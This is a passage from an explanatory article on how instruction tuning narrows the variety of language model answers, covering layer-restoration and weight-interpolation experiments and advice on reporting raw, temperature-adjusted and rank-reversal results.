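To choose the layers, they asked each hybrid for random digits and letters within a stated range, such as 0 to 5. They picked the hybrid whose valid answers had the highest entropy, among those that gave valid answers at least 90% as much probability as the tuned model did. They therefore restored six layers in Llama, sixteen in Qwen and eleven in Gemma. On creative writing, variety rose by an average of 42.5% and judged quality fell by 2.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park, the entropy of the correct answers more than doubled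 while precision fell by 1.8%.

The gains remained when all the models ran at a temperature of 1.5, which suggests that restoring layers has an effect that raising the temperature doesn't. The choice of layers also mattered. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model had little effect, and restoring them at the end sometimes reduced quality. So at least some of the narrowing depends on particular layers.

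The July study did something similar with all the weights at once. It took the change that tuning made to Qwen 2.5's weights, added different fractions of it to the base model, and measured how far the answers were from a requested distribution. The average distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The prompt was the same throughout, so the chat template can't explain the difference.

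Neither experiment asked the altered models for opinions. Zhang, Wang and Soh also chose layers that gave high entropy on random digits, so a hybrid could give more varied opinions without matching the base model's. A useful test would check whether the hybrid returns to the base model's order of answers on questions where tuning reversed it. If it did, tuning's changes to the restored layers would be partly responsible for the reversal. This wouldn't show that the tuned model had kept the old opinion, because the restored weights came from the base model. Testing what the tuned model itself can still express requires changing the prompt instead of the weights.

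### What to report

A study should report the raw results, the temperature-adjusted results and the number of rank reversals together, because each can mislead without the others. Raw results show what users get, but can make two models with the same preferences look different. Adjusted results correct for confidence, but hide that less popular answers have almost disappeared. A count of rank reversals treats a model that gives its second choice 40% of the time the same as one that never gives it.

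Suppose the leading answer to a two-option question averages 68% in the base model and 90% in the tuned one. With a temperature of 3, the tuned model's difference from the base model falls close to the noise floor on held-out questions. The two models favour different answers on 4% of questions, while rewording the questions changes the base model's own favoured answer on 3%. A fair summary is that the tuned model favours the same answers as the base model on these questions but gives the less popular ones about a third as often. Saying that tuning left the model's values unchanged, or that it made them more extreme, would be too strong.

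If the order reversed on 20% of questions instead, the study should list those questions with both models' raw probabilities, so readers can see whether the questions share a subject or a political direction.

The same report should include free-text answers and the share of them that present both sides. Distributions that the model describes should appear separately, labeled to show whether the prompt asked about the public or about the model's own answer.
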